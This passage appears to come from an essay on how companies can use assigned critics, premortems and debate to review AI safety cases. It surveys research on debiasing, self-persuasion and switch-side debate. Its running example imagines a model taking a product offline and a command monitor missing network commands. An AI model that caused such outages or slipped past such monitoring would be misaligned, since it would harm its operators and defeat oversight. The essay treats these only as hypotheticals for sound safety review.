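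The law students were assigned a role and also stood to earn money if they won, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the role from the effect of the pay. A company that only assigns a critic provides the role without the pay. If it also rewards the critic for winning, it adds a motive, though wanting a bonus is different from wanting to stay safe.

### People who imagine that a claim is false

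People can imagine the opposite possibility without having a stake in the outcome or facing an opponent. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the Opposite*, compared this with simply asking people to be fair, in two experiments with 150 participants in total. In one, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read about research on whether it deters murder. People tend to find research that agrees with them more convincing. The experimenters asked some participants to be as objective and unbiased as possible, and others to consider at each step whether they would have rated the same study as highly if it had produced the opposite result. In the other experiment, participants chose questions to find out whether a stranger had a certain personality.

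In both experiments, considering the opposite reduced bias more than being asked to be fair did. This is probably because biased people already think they are being fair, so asking them to be fair gives them nothing new to do. Considering the opposite gives them a specific question to answer. For example, a reviewer of the coding company's safety case could ask whether the team would have accepted the result if the monitor had missed 40 of the 300 commands, or dismissed the test as unrealistic. If the team would have rejected the test after a bad result, a good result from it shouldn't count for much either.

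The technique has also worked on experts. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) studied anchoring, the tendency for a number someone has just heard to pull their own estimate towards it. They asked people in the car trade to value a used car after hearing a suggested price. Experts who first listed reasons why the price might be wrong were less influenced by it. This study didn't replicate the death penalty experiment, but both measured how biased people's judgments were and didn't count the flaws they found.

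In *Back to the Future*, Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989) asked people to explain events, and varied whether the event lay in the past or the future and whether it was certain or merely possible. People who treated the outcome as certain gave longer explanations with more specific happenings. The event's timing mattered much less.

The psychologist Gary Klein based a method for project teams on this idea, called the premortem. The leader announces that the plan has failed badly. Everyone spends a few minutes writing down why, the team collects the reasons, and the planners look for ways to strengthen the plan. At the coding company, the leader might say that six months have passed and the model has just taken the product offline for two days. Because the team assumes the failure has happened, nobody can answer "probably not", as they could if asked in an ordinary review whether anything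 could go wrong.

In their 1989 research, Mitchell and her colleagues compared the explanations that people produced, but didn't check whether those explanations came true. Klein's article *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007) credits this research with a 30% improvement in people's ability to identify correctly the reasons for future outcomes, and the word "correctly" goes beyond the evidence. An engineer who runs a premortem can expect a longer and more concrete list of possible failures, but still has to find out which of them are real flaws. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) later found that a premortem lowered people's confidence in a plan more than ordinary critique did, but they didn't show how many of those people's worries were sound.

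A company can put the premortem question to reviewers with no assigned side, to assigned critics, or even to the people who wrote the safety case. An experiment that gave a premortem only to the assigned critics would make any effect of imagining the failure look like an effect of the assignment.

### Can asking for too many objections backfire?

Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, reported that thinking of ten reasons against a view helped less than thinking of a few. They were studying hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know how something turned out to think it was likely all along. Fifty-six students read about the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some learned that a particular side had won, then listed either 2 or 10 ways the other side could have won.

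Students who listed 2 ways the other outcome could have happened put its probability at 45% on average. Those asked for 10 put it at 24%, even though they had written down more ways for it to happen. Students who didn't know the outcome and listed nothing gave 55%. In a second experiment, 79 students read that one outcome was the real one and then estimated its probability. They gave 58% if they listed nothing, 54% if they listed 2 alternatives, and 68% if they tried to list 10. The drop from 58% to 54% wasn't statistically significant, so that comparison doesn't show that listing 2 alternatives helped.

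Sanna and colleagues explain the reversal by how the task felt. Thinking of 2 alternatives is easy, but thinking of 10 is hard. In the first experiment, students asked for 10 came up with fewer than 7 on average. People then seem to infer from the difficulty that there can't be many alternatives. Similarly, a critic told to find 10 flaws in a safety argument might get stuck at 6 and become more confident in the argument. Sanna and Schwarz (2004) proposed almost exactly this for plans, suggesting that thinking of 12 ways to fail has the same effect as thinking of 3 ways to succeed.

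The explanation suggests that it may help to put the difficulty of thinking of examples down to one's own lack of knowledge. In *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, a follow-up by Sanna and Schwarz, people listed 4 or 12 ways in which a football game or the 2000 US presidential election could have gone differently. The longer list increased hindsight bias, except among people who explained the difficulty this way. Similarly, a critic who struggles to find flaws in a monitor may be less likely to conclude that it has none if they put the difficulty down to not knowing enough about it.

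There are serious reasons to doubt all of this. Retraction Watch's *University of Michigan psychologist resigns following concerns by statistical sleuth Simonsohn* (2012) reports that Sanna left the university in May 2012, some months after another psychologist, Uri Simonsohn, presented evidence of odd statistical patterns in Sanna's work. Sanna asked one journal to retract three papers from 2009 to 2011, including one about this same feeling of ease or difficulty. In a retraction notice for another 2009 paper, in *Psychological Science*, he wrote that its data were invalid and that he alone was responsible. Retraction Watch's *Retraction eight appears for social psychologist Lawrence Sanna* reports his eighth retraction.

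Those facts don't prove that anything was wrong with the Gurkha experiments, which are years older than the papers from 2009 to 2011. But the effects in Sanna's work on ease are suspiciously large. Replication Index's *Aber bitte ohne Sanna* (2021), a post on a blog about replication in psychology, examined nine of them and found that all exceeded one standard deviation, far larger than other researchers' results. The follow-up on football and the election can't settle the matter, because Sanna was an author of that too.

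The wider idea, that people judge by how easily examples come to mind, has much more research behind it, but it is also disputed. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017) combined 263 studies and found a medium-sized effect. They estimated that publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results, had inflated it by up to about a third, which would still leave a real effect. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) argues that this correction was too small and that publication bias can account for the whole effect. It cites as support the only registered replication, meaning one whose researchers committed to their plan in advance.

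The backfire is best treated as unproven. Even if it is real, it affects what critics believe about the argument, not necessarily the quality of their objections. The engineer who checks the list hasn't struggled to write it, and can still recognize a real flaw that is listed ninth. A company could easily guard against the backfire by asking critics for as many objections as they can find, rather than a set number, and by never accepting "we tried hard to think of more and couldn't" as evidence that the model is safe.

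## Does arguing an assigned side change what the advocate believes?

An engineer assigned to attack a safety argument may start with no opinion about whether it is sound and, after a few hours of collecting objections, sincerely believe that it isn't. This shift in belief toward the side one has to argue is called self-persuasion. It matters because a company with a long list of objections will be tempted to ask the critic which ones are serious.

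Ordinary court cases are a poor place to study whether arguing a side changes what someone believes. A lawyer may hire an expert who already agrees with her, so an expert who leans towards the client may have leaned that way from the start. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* points out that field studies can detect such partiality but can't explain it. Isolating the effect of arguing requires assigning the sides at random.

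### Debaters who get their side by chance

Debating tournaments routinely assign debaters a side to argue. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022, *Self-Persuasion*) ran experiments at four international tournaments, with 473 debaters from 58 countries and 19 motions. In each round, the debaters learned the motion and their side, then had 15 minutes to prepare without doing any research. They completed one survey just before speaking and another after the hour-long debate. Everyone knew that sides were assigned at random, so nobody could treat the assignment as evidence of which side was right.

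One motion regretted the European Union's introduction of freedom of movement. The surveys measured three things:

- **Factual beliefs.** Debaters gave the probability that a statement useful to one side was true. For this motion, one statement was that more than 35% of British people in a 2018 poll saw more disadvantages than advantages for their country in the Schengen Area, Europe's zone without border checks.
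- **Confidence.** Debaters gave the probability that the side proposing the motion would win at least half of the other debates on it. Leaving out their own debate meant that faith in their own speaking skills didn't count.
- **Attitudes.** Debaters divided up to €10 between a neutral charity and one whose cause matched a side of the motion.

On the two probability questions, a more accurate answer raised a debater's chance of winning a cash prize. A debater who reported a probability p won with probability 1 − (1 − p)² if the statement was true and 1 − p² if it was false. Suppose a debater thinks a statement is 70% likely to be true. Reporting 70% gives a 79% chance of the prize (0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51). Reporting 100% out of loyalty to the team lowers the chance to 70%, so debaters had a reason to give their real beliefs.

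At the start of the tournaments, the future proposers and opponents of each motion had the same factual beliefs on average. The next table shows the gap between the two groups' beliefs once they knew their sides.

| Measure | Gap before the debate | Gap after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Factual beliefs | 7.2 percentage points | 5.1 points |
| Confidence | 5.9 points (6.9 online) | 7.9 points (online only) |
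| Attitudes | 0.10 steps on a nine-step scale | 0.20 steps |

Before the debate, the gaps in factual beliefs and confidence were each about a quarter of a standard deviation. The gap in donations was not statistically significant until after the debate.

These gaps are between advocates on opposite sides, so they overstate how far an advocate moves from a neutral view. Adjudicators at the online tournaments answered the same factual questions and averaged 54.6 on a scale where higher numbers favour the motion, compared with 60.5 for its proposers and 51.5 for its opponents. On average, advocates were only about 3 to 6 points away from the neutral adjudicators.

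The shift toward the assigned side was small but persistent. After an hour of debate, online debaters could think of more arguments for the other side (3.5 on average, up from 2.8), but there was no reliable sign that the two sides had moved closer together. About 80% of the post-debate gap in factual beliefs remained on the second day of the online tournaments. Factual disagreement between left-wing and right-wing debaters did shrink during the debates, from 4.6 points to 1.4. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that disagreement lasts when people have to keep arguing their side. An attacker may therefore fully understand the developer's reply to an objection and remain about as convinced of the objection as before.

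Debaters with more years of practice showed a smaller gap in factual beliefs (about 4 points, compared with 10 among the rest), but they were just as overconfident about their side's chances. Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 made no clear difference to either measure. The adjudicators predicted the shift and slightly overestimated its size.

Averaged over all three measures, the effect in the tournaments was about 21% of the average effect in seven laboratory studies of self-persuasion. Without donations, where the effect was near zero, the figure would be about 28%. Schwardmann and colleagues suspect that the laboratory effects are larger because researchers pick topics with plenty of room for bias and journals prefer large effects. An exact replication of one of the seven studies found an effect about half the original size. The effect also varied widely by topic within the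 tournaments. On a motion about hiring private military companies to fight terrorism, the shift in factual beliefs was more than three times the average, so a quarter of a standard deviation is not a constant that can be applied to safety reviews.

One theory of why advocates come to believe their assigned side is that people deceive themselves because sincere speakers are more persuasive. In support of this, debaters whose beliefs fit their side before they knew the motion got slightly higher scores from the adjudicators, though the result is only marginally significant. If the effect is real, a judge who relies on persuasiveness will favour critics who believe their objections, whether or not the objections are right.

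The other theory explains the shift without self-deception. Debaters thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other, and apparently forgot that they had looked mainly for arguments on one side. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this imbalance explains 14% of the shift in factual beliefs and 44% of the shift in confidence, although the estimate depends on strong assumptions. In *Self-Persuasion When Incentivized to Persuade Other People*, Zhang and Rand (2024) designed an experiment to separate the two theories by comparing people paid to persuade with people paid only to summarise one side's arguments. If summarising shifts beliefs just as much, even a reviewer with no assigned side could come to overrate a list of defeaters by writing it.

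### Lawyers and expert witnesses

A safety reviewer's situation is closer to a lawyer's than a debater's, because the reviewer has more time and works from a large file of evidence. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, put 391 law students in groups of three for an insider-trading case, with one student arguing for the government, one arguing for the accused trader and one acting as the judge. Afterwards, about half of the government's advocates predicted that the government would win, compared with 40% of the judges and 20% of the trader's advocates.

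That 30-point gap is not directly comparable with the debaters' 7 points, because it counts yes-or-no predictions, and a small change in belief can change the predictions of many undecided people. Spamann notes that the gap is consistent with 70% of the students having no bias. Most students had known their side for 40 minutes or less, and those who had known it for five days were no more biased. In two of the six classes, he reminded half the students to answer as a "neutral, sober observer". The reminder had no detectable effect, but the groups were too small to rule out a modest one.

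In *Role-Induced Bias in Court*, Engel and Glöckner (2012) tested whether an assigned role changes how advocates see the evidence. They asked 149 students to act as interns for the prosecution or the defence in a case of theft from a company safe. The students spent 20 minutes sketching a speech for their side. Their role then ended, and they could earn €5 by predicting how real judges had decided the case. Of the prosecution's interns, 64% predicted a conviction, compared with 50% of the defence's. In a second experiment, 92 students had a one-in-ten chance of €100 for a correct prediction, and the figures were 56% and 40%. Each difference is of borderline statistical significance, but both are in the same direction.

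Before reading about the theft, the students had rated similar evidence in harmless everyday stories, such as how strongly a witness's 95% certainty indicated who had brought a colleague flowers. They rated the evidence again after the case. Most of the change came from giving less weight to evidence against their own side, while their ratings of the evidence for it hardly changed. This reweighing, rather than differences in which documents they looked up, accounted for the effect of the role on their predictions.

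A critic assigned to argue against the coding company's monitor could likewise come to feel that 300 blocked commands prove very little, without having found anything wrong with the tests. The critic's lower opinion of the tests would not be an undermining defeater, because it gives an engineer no reason to distrust them.

An assigned side can sway professionals too. Murrie and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders' files, and misled some into thinking they worked for the prosecution and others for the defence. On two standard tools for judging risk, those who thought they worked for the prosecution tended to give offenders higher scores, by up to 0.85 standard deviations. The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* reports that the bias was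 much larger on the tool that left more to the expert's judgment. A company could therefore ask its critic narrow questions, such as whether the tests covered network commands, rather than ask for a general rating of how dangerous the model is.

The effect doesn't always appear. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) asked 159 psychologists and psychology students to judge whether a witness's statement was credible, on behalf of the defence, the victim's side or the court. Credibility ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, but those working for the defence put more emphasis on evidence against the statement than those working for the victim's side. So an assigned side may skew a critic's account of the evidence even when it doesn't change their verdict.

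### Advocates who list the weaknesses of their own case

Warning people that their assigned side may bias their judgment doesn't seem to reduce the bias. In experiments that Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and others ran in the 1990s, pairs of students negotiated over a motorcycle accident. One played the injured rider, who was suing for $100,000, and the other played the driver. Both read the same file and guessed what a judge who had read it would award. The riders' guesses were almost twice as high as the drivers' on average. Participants who were warned about this bias expected it in their opponents but thought they were immune themselves.

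However, people who learned their role only after reading the file showed no such bias. A company could easily copy this by having its critics read the safety case and write down an opinion before they learn which side they will argue.

In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) tested a remedy for people who already know their side. They asked half of 98 business students to think carefully about the weaknesses in their own case and list them. Among the other half, riders expected $21,783 more than drivers did, and 35% of pairs failed to settle. Among those who made the list, the gap was $4,676 and 4% of pairs failed to settle. The experiment had just 49 pairs, so the size of the remaining gap is uncertain, but the improvement is large.

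Later results are less encouraging. Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers’ Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, repeated the exercise with 468 law students acting as the two sides' lawyers. Listing weaknesses again removed the gap between the sides' predictions of the judge's award. It barely changed the gap between their opinions of a fair settlement, which was $16,351 without the list and $15,684 with it. They also report that researchers who tried a similar remedy on practising lawyers with real cases found no benefit, perhaps because those lawyers had more invested in the outcome.

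In a safety review, listing weaknesses seems most likely to help when the critic has to predict something that another person will check, such as whether an engineer will uphold an objection. It may not help much in deciding whether a safety case is "good enough", which is partly a value judgment, like the fairness of a settlement.

### Would switching sides cancel the bias?

If arguing one side biases a critic towards it, arguing the other side afterwards might undo the bias. Stark and Milyavsky class the instruction to list weaknesses as a mild form of arguing against one's own opinion, so its success with students gives some reason to think this could work. But listing weaknesses takes only a few minutes and doesn't involve wanting to win, so the result may not carry over to arguing an assigned side.

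Engel and Glöckner's explanation, however, is that once people have settled on an interpretation of a case, they bend new evidence to fit it, even after their goal has changed. A critic who attacks first might then defend the safety case half-heartedly and end up as sceptical as before. Or the second role might replace the bias from the first with a new one. Engel and Glöckner also cite research in which such distortions faded with time, so a few days' break might help as much as a second role.

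None of the experimenters above tested this. The tournament debaters often changed sides between rounds, but each round had a new motion, so nobody argued both sides of the same question. Students in classroom debates sometimes do, so those debates are a better place to look for evidence.

Suppose a researcher finds that neutral readers think there is a 60% chance that a safety argument is sound, while people who have only attacked it say 55% and people who have only defended it say 65%. For a proper test, the researcher would then ask new people to both attack and defend the argument, with half of them attacking first.

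| What a second role does | Attack, then defend | Defend, then attack | Average of everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancels the first bias | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Replaces it | 65% | 55% | 60% |
| Leaves it in place | 55% | 65% | 60% |

The overall average would show perfect balance in every case, even if every participant finished with a bias, so the results for the two orders have to be reported separately.

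Companies that want a balanced estimate can assign the two sides to different people and average their answers. In the online tournaments, the midpoint between proposers' and opponents' factual beliefs was 56.0, close to the adjudicators' 54.6. Averaging works only if the two biases are about equally strong, but Engel and Glöckner's prosecution interns changed their view of the evidence more than the defence interns did.

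### How much is a critic's confidence worth?

None of these researchers counted flaws in a safety argument. Self-persuasion makes a critic's confidence weaker evidence of a flaw, because some of that confidence comes from the assignment rather than from the argument being critiqued. The critic's objection can still be correct.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a quarter of all objections are real flaws. A free reviewer says "I'm sure" about 60% of the real flaws and 20% of the shallow objections, so this reviewer's certainty raises the chance of a real flaw from 25% to 50%. An assigned attacker is more easily convinced and is sure about 70% of the real flaws and 40% of the shallow objections, so the attacker's certainty raises the chance only to about 37%. That certainty is still evidence, but the company should not skip the check because of it.

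Self-persuasion can also lengthen the list of objections. If the critic raises only objections with an estimated chance of success of at least 20%, and the role inflates those estimates by 5 points, the critic will also raise objections whose real chance is 15% to 20%. Because the critic is following the rule honestly, a somewhat higher penalty could correct for this, but only if the company knew the size of the bias.

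This complicates Mill's preference for critics who believe what they argue. An assigned critic may come to believe the assigned position, and so gain some of a sincere critic's persistence and persuasive force. But that belief may rest only on having argued for it, and a listener may not be able to tell an assigned critic from a sincere one without asking for the evidence.

The critic's ranking of the objections may be unreliable too. The order would survive if the role inflated every objection equally, but Engel and Glöckner's students mostly marked down the evidence against their side. That would inflate an objection most when the evidence against it is strong, so weak objections could rank too high. The critic should write the best available reply to each objection before ranking them, or the company should have someone else rank them.

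## Does practice in debating both sides make people better critics?

People who argue one side tend to drift towards it, as the tournament debaters did. Debate coaches have long made students argue both sides, and many believe this teaches people to spot weak points in any argument, including their own. If they are right, a company could train its reviewers through switch-side debate and then let them review safety arguments without assigning them a side. That would work only if the skill carries over to arguments the reviewers have never seen.

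### How a switch-side tournament works

In American policy debate, teams of two argue about the same motion for a whole school year. The 2020–21 high-school motion called for substantial criminal justice reform in forensic science, policing or sentencing. A team debates four to eight times at a tournament and switches sides during it, according to the J.W. Patterson Foundation's beginners' handbook, *2020 Debate 101* (2020). A team may therefore have to attack a reform similar to one it proposed earlier the same day.

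The team opposing the motion doesn't have to defend things as they are. *Policy Debate Training* (Steiner and Panetta, 2021) explains that a team opposing a motion to legalize recreational drugs may instead propose a better way of legalizing them. A critic of the coding company's safety argument could similarly accept that the model is useful and argue for a smaller trial.

Coaches mostly defend switching sides as education. Steiner and Panetta argue that debaters listen more carefully to an argument if they may have to make it themselves in the next round, and that people who only argue one side come to identify with it. Switching sides also makes a tournament easier to run. If every team kept one side all day, 12 teams for the motion and 8 against would leave 4 without opponents.

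### Is it honest to argue what you don't believe?

American debate teachers argued for more than a decade about the ethics of having students debate both sides. The dispute began with the college motion for 1954–55, that the United States should recognize the communist government of China. Senator Joseph McCarthy's campaign against supposed communists was losing support by then, but the military academies at West Point and Annapolis still refused to debate the motion. Greene and Hicks report in *Debating Conviction* that some people feared a form of self-persuasion, in which students who spoke for the motion would become more open to communist propaganda.

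Richard Murphy made the best-known case against the practice in *The Ethics of Debating Both Sides* (1957). He regarded debate as a kind of public speaking and held that a "public statement is a public commitment". On this view, people who argue for whatever side they are given break a rule that listeners rely on. Murphy objected especially to tournaments that required students to switch sides, because those with a sincere view could not argue only for that view.

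Dennis Day replied in *The Ethics of Democratic Debate* (1966) that fanatics endangered democracy more than insincere students did. He wanted students to argue against their own views so that they would learn to express other people's convictions well. Other defenders compared debate to a laboratory, where students could try out an argument without committing to it.

Greene and Hicks, who had both coached debate, returned to the dispute in *Lost Convictions* (2005). They argued that Day had moved debaters' conviction from the policy they were defending to debate itself as the right way to decide. They thought this suited the Cold War, when free speech served as proof of American superiority, and they compared it to the detachment that professional analysts cite as a reason to trust their judgment. They objected that defenders of debating both sides present one historically peculiar kind of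 training as if it were neutral, but they did not conclude that people should argue only for what they believe.

Greene and Hicks also discuss a criticism from black debaters and scholars. Lawrence Grandpre objects that debaters treat black suffering as a reason for or against a policy, to use if it helps them win, rather than as something real they have to face.

Defenders have answered some of these criticisms. Star Muir argued in 1993 that debating both sides involves understanding the arguments and building the best case the facts allow, as well as speaking persuasively. In 2007 Eric English and colleagues described switch-side debate as a protection against fundamentalism, because it breaks the habit of dividing people into "us" and "them". Greene and Hicks find this account too heroic and say it confuses having convictions with being a fundamentalist. Some student debaters have started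 quoting *Lost Convictions* in tournaments to attack switch-side debate. *Defending Switch-Sides Contest Debating*, a post on the debate blog The 3NR, supplies three passages that their opponents can quote in reply.

A company can largely meet Murphy's objection by labelling a counter-case as an assignment, so that nobody mistakes it for the writer's opinion. Grandpre's objection is harder to meet. A reviewer who has learned to treat every harm as a point for one side may write "the model could delete hospital records" because it sounds bad, without checking whether the model can access them.

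### Government agencies that have tried it

Switch-side debate has some precedent in expert review. Mitchell (2010), in *Switch-side debating meets demand-driven rhetoric of science*, describes US agencies that worked with outside scholars to build structured debates into intelligence assessment and policy planning. He traces the method to *dissoi logoi*, the ancient Greek practice of airing several sides of a hard question, and considers whether the agencies should worry about the ideological baggage that critics see in it.

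One example is the Water Wars debates, which the US Environmental Protection Agency hosted in 2008 with student debaters from several universities, including Wake Forest and Michigan State. Steiner and Panetta say the agency later reported that the students' arguments had made a positive contribution.

This resembles a review in which a company invites skilled outsiders to argue both for and against its safety case while its engineers listen. The outsiders bring practice in research and argument, and the engineers know the system. But a host's favourable report is weak evidence that the method finds more flaws than an ordinary review.

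Other agency debates have had different purposes. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses maps and satellite images for the US government, hosted 27 students for a debate tournament and career expo in April 2024 (NGA, 2024). A second tournament that November was part of a recruiting drive, and the students debated clean energy. NGA says its staff judged them on reasoning, communication and problem-solving. The agency evidently thinks debaters make good employees, but it wasn't using them to check its own analysis.

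### What happens to students who debate

Some teachers use debate to make students argue against their own opinions. Oakland University (2024) advises teachers to find out which side each student supports, by a show of hands or a secret ballot, and then assign each student the opposite side.

Budesheim and Lundquist tested this kind of assignment in the 1990s. They held debates in three college courses and randomly assigned students to argue for or against their existing opinion. Students who argued for their own opinion showed biased assimilation, the tendency to read mixed evidence as support for one's own view. Arguing against their own opinion reduced this bias.

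Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than most research on debate, but self-persuasion could produce much the same result without making anyone more open-minded. Suppose two students both rate their support for a policy at 7 out of 9, and each moves half a point towards the side they argue. The student who argues for the policy finishes at 7.5 and looks more entrenched, while the student who argues against it finishes at 6.5 and looks more balanced, even though their own speeches swayed them equally.

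A company could still use this result. If most of its reviewers want to release the model, assigning them to attack the safety case may moderate their views. Assigning the same role to people who already distrust the model would make their views more extreme. But Budesheim and Lundquist's students each argued only one side, so the experiment tests the effect of arguing an assigned position, not of switching sides.

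Larger claims about debate and critical thinking often rest on a meta-analysis by Allen, Berkowitz, Hunt and Louden (1999), which combined studies of several kinds of communication training. The average correlation between training and critical thinking was 0.18 in studies that followed students over time and 0.20 in studies that compared different students. In *Diversity in United States forensics*, Allen adds that competitive forensics (speech and debate contests) improved critical thinking more than classes in public speaking or argumentation did.

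The meta-analysis describes its result as a 44% increase in critical thinking ability, which makes the effect sound much larger than it is. The figure comes from displaying a correlation of 0.18 as success rates of 59% with training and 41% without it (50% plus or minus half of 18%). 59 is 44% more than 41, but test scores didn't rise by 44%. In the units used for most experiments, a correlation of 0.18 is a difference of about 0.37 standard deviations, which is useful but modest.

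Even that may be too high. Students who choose to debate may already think more critically than their classmates, which would inflate comparisons between different students. Following the same students over time avoids this problem, but students improve anyway. *Does College Teach Critical Thinking?* (Huber and Kuncel, 2015) combined many studies and found that critical thinking improves substantially over a normal college education. Comparing debaters' scores in their first and last years will therefore attribute some of that improvement to debate.

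In *Resolved*, the best large study of school debating, Schueler and Larned (2024) followed 3,515 Boston students who joined a debate team at some point over ten school years. They compared each student's test scores in years with and without debate, so permanent differences between debaters and other students can't explain the gains. The next table gives the gains in standard deviations.

| Students | Reading | Maths |
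|---|---|---|
| All debaters | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Lowest quarter by earlier test scores | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Highest quarter by earlier test scores | 0.10 | 0.06 |

The average reading gain was about two-thirds of a typical year's progress, and students had spent an average of only 1.4 years on a team. The gain was larger on comprehension and analysis questions (0.10), such as finding the evidence for a claim, than on grammar, vocabulary and punctuation questions (0.06). This is roughly what one would expect if debate made people better at analysing arguments.

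Schueler and Larned take the small maths gain as a sign that the reading gain isn't just an effect of who joins. A student who joins a team in an unusually good year would probably do better in both subjects. If such good years explain the whole maths gain and help reading equally, about 0.07 of the reading gain could still be due to debate. That would be a worthwhile improvement, especially for the weakest readers.

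The tests didn't measure whether students could find flaws that an expert could confirm. Schueler and Larned want better measures of critical thinking and argumentation in future research. All the debaters were volunteers, and nobody knows what would happen if a school made everyone join or a company sent its whole safety team for debate training. The largest gains also went to students who read poorly, and safety engineers presumably read well.

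Debating involves much more than switching sides. The Boston students read difficult non-fiction, worked with coaches, practised speaking and competed in front of judges. A league in which everyone kept one side all year might have produced the same reading gains. None of these studies made that comparison, so they can't show that switching sides had any effect.

Students may become better critics by watching debates, without taking part. Tao and Griffith (2020), in *Making Critical Thinking Skills Training Explicit, Engaging, and Effective through Live Debates*, had 45 British undergraduates watch their two teachers debate current politics for about ten minutes on three occasions. The teachers tossed a coin for sides and afterwards explained which critical thinking skills they had used. Over the term, the students wrote five short critiques of academic articles or chapters. Their marks on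 the fourth, after two debates, were 3 to 5 points higher on average than on the first three. Marks did not rise in this way the following year, when the same course ran without the debates.

Writing these critiques is closer to a safety reviewer's work than taking a reading test is. But the teachers told the students there were no right or wrong answers and marked them on the skills they displayed, so a well-written but shallow objection could have earned a good mark. The study also had no randomized control group. If the improvement is real, it may come from the explanations, which a company could give its reviewers without having them debate.

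### Arguing to win and arguing to agree

Deanna Kuhn and Amanda Crowell (2011) followed middle-school students through a three-year course in which pairs of students who shared a position debated opposing pairs by computer. When the students later wrote essays on a topic they hadn't discussed, they addressed both sides more often than students from a comparison class, which had spent the time on teacher-led discussion and essay writing.

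This is some of the better evidence that practice in argument carries over to a new subject. But Kuhn and Crowell's students mostly argued for views they held, so people can apparently learn to consider the other side without arguing for it. They may instead need an opponent who responds to their arguments.

Mark Felton, Merce Garcia-Mila and their colleagues varied the goal instead. In a typical experiment, they paired people who disagreed and asked some pairs to persuade each other and others to reach agreement. In *Arguing to Agree* (2015), Felton, Crowell and Liu had participants discuss capital punishment and then write an essay defending their own opinion. Those who had tried to reach agreement were more likely to mention claims that challenged their position and to reconcile those claims with it. They also made more use of their partner's points. Villarroel, Felton and Garcia-Mila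 (2016) likewise found that students who had sought agreement made better use of evidence against their own view than those who had tried to persuade.

The people who argued to reach agreement used opposing evidence better. This is a problem for tournament debate, because switching sides doesn't remove the wish to win, which Stevens and Cohen call an adversarial attitude.

However, using opposing evidence in an essay is different from finding flaws in someone else's argument. People who want to agree may let a weak claim pass to keep the conversation friendly, even if they would attack it when trying to win. These experiments measured how fairly people wrote afterwards and didn't count the errors they caught. A company might therefore have two critics first try to win, attacking and defending the safety case as hard as they can, and then work together to list the objections they both think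 an engineer should check. The second stage should reduce the number of shallow objections, though nobody seems to have tested the combination on a safety case.

### What do debate judges reward?

Debaters learn to do whatever wins debates, so what they learn depends on how judges choose the winner. In policy debate, judges usually treat an unanswered argument as conceded, which rewards debaters for making many arguments quickly. In a documentary shown by the public television station KIXE, one speaker calls talking faster "just another tool" because it gets more arguments out. A coach in the same film tells a student to emphasize the words "nuclear war" in a passage about North Korea's missiles.

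Suppose a debater can state a shallow objection in 15 seconds, and the opponent needs 45 seconds to refute it. If each has five minutes, the first debater can raise 20 objections and the opponent can refute only 6. A judge who counts unanswered objections as conceded would credit the first debater with 14 points that the opponent could have refuted with more time.

This would do less damage in a safety review with no time limit, because an engineer could check all 20 objections later. But if each check takes an hour, that would still take half a working week. A critic with tournament habits would, like Ben in the first section, produce a long list with low precision, perhaps without Ben's extra hits.

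The incentive to answer everything also encourages useful thoroughness. Education Next's *Making the Case for Student Debate Leagues* describes Boston students who practise taking notes by writing down as many items as they can from the rapid lyrics of a Billy Joel song. Debaters do this so that they can track and answer every point. A reviewer of a long safety case needs the same thoroughness, because a claim that nobody has examined could be the one that fails.

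In Wake Forest University's *Judges Ballots 2008* (2008), a judge of a debate between Wake Forest and Dartmouth writes that the best final speakers work out which arguments they need to win and which they don't. The judge finds this hard to teach and advises students to judge high-school debates, because it shows them how much effort most debaters waste.

That is one judge's opinion, but a company could easily act on it by having its critics take turns checking other people's objections. A critic who has spent a day investigating 20 vague complaints about a monitor may be more selective when writing their next list.

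### From policy motions to safety cases

Some of a good debater's skill is knowledge of the topic. Policy debaters spend months reading about one motion, and by the end of the year they know the usual arguments and the best replies. With a safety case, they would have to learn the subject from scratch. A champion debater may ask good general questions, such as whether the tests resemble ordinary use, but could easily miss that the monitor's log leaves out commands sent over a network, which an engineer with no debating experience might notice quickly.

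The maths results from Boston don't settle whether debate helps with technical material, because solving maths problems is different from criticizing a technical argument. Kuhn and Crowell's students applied the skill they had practised on some social issues to another social issue, but those topics are much more alike than criminal justice and software monitoring.

A fair test would randomly assign engineers to three groups with equal hours of training. One group would debate both sides of some old safety cases, another would argue only one side throughout, and the third would write ordinary reviews and have an expert check every objection. All of them would then review a new safety case with planted errors, without an assigned side, and the researchers would count the planted errors they found and the false alarms they raised. If the first two groups did equally well, switching sides would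 have added no benefit beyond that of practice in debating.

The third group might well do best. Debaters usually learn from the result whether they persuaded the judge, which is poor feedback for learning which objections are true. Reviewers who see an expert's check learn that the complaint about biased staff was wrong and the one about the reviewers' advance warning was right. A company that prefers debates could give its debaters the same information by checking their objections after each round and awarding points only for the correct ones.

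## Does a role-played dissenter help a group as much as a real one?

Even when critics are well trained, someone else usually decides how to respond to their objections. Managers who hear that the monitor may miss network commands can investigate, or they can think up replies and release the model anyway. Their choice may depend on whether they think the critic believes the objection. Experiments on this question have mostly been about job candidates, investments and legal claims, so they apply to safety reviews only by analogy.

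### The same script, sincere or assigned

In 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues published two experiments in which the dissenter's words stayed the same and only the sincerity of the dissent varied. She describes both in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018).

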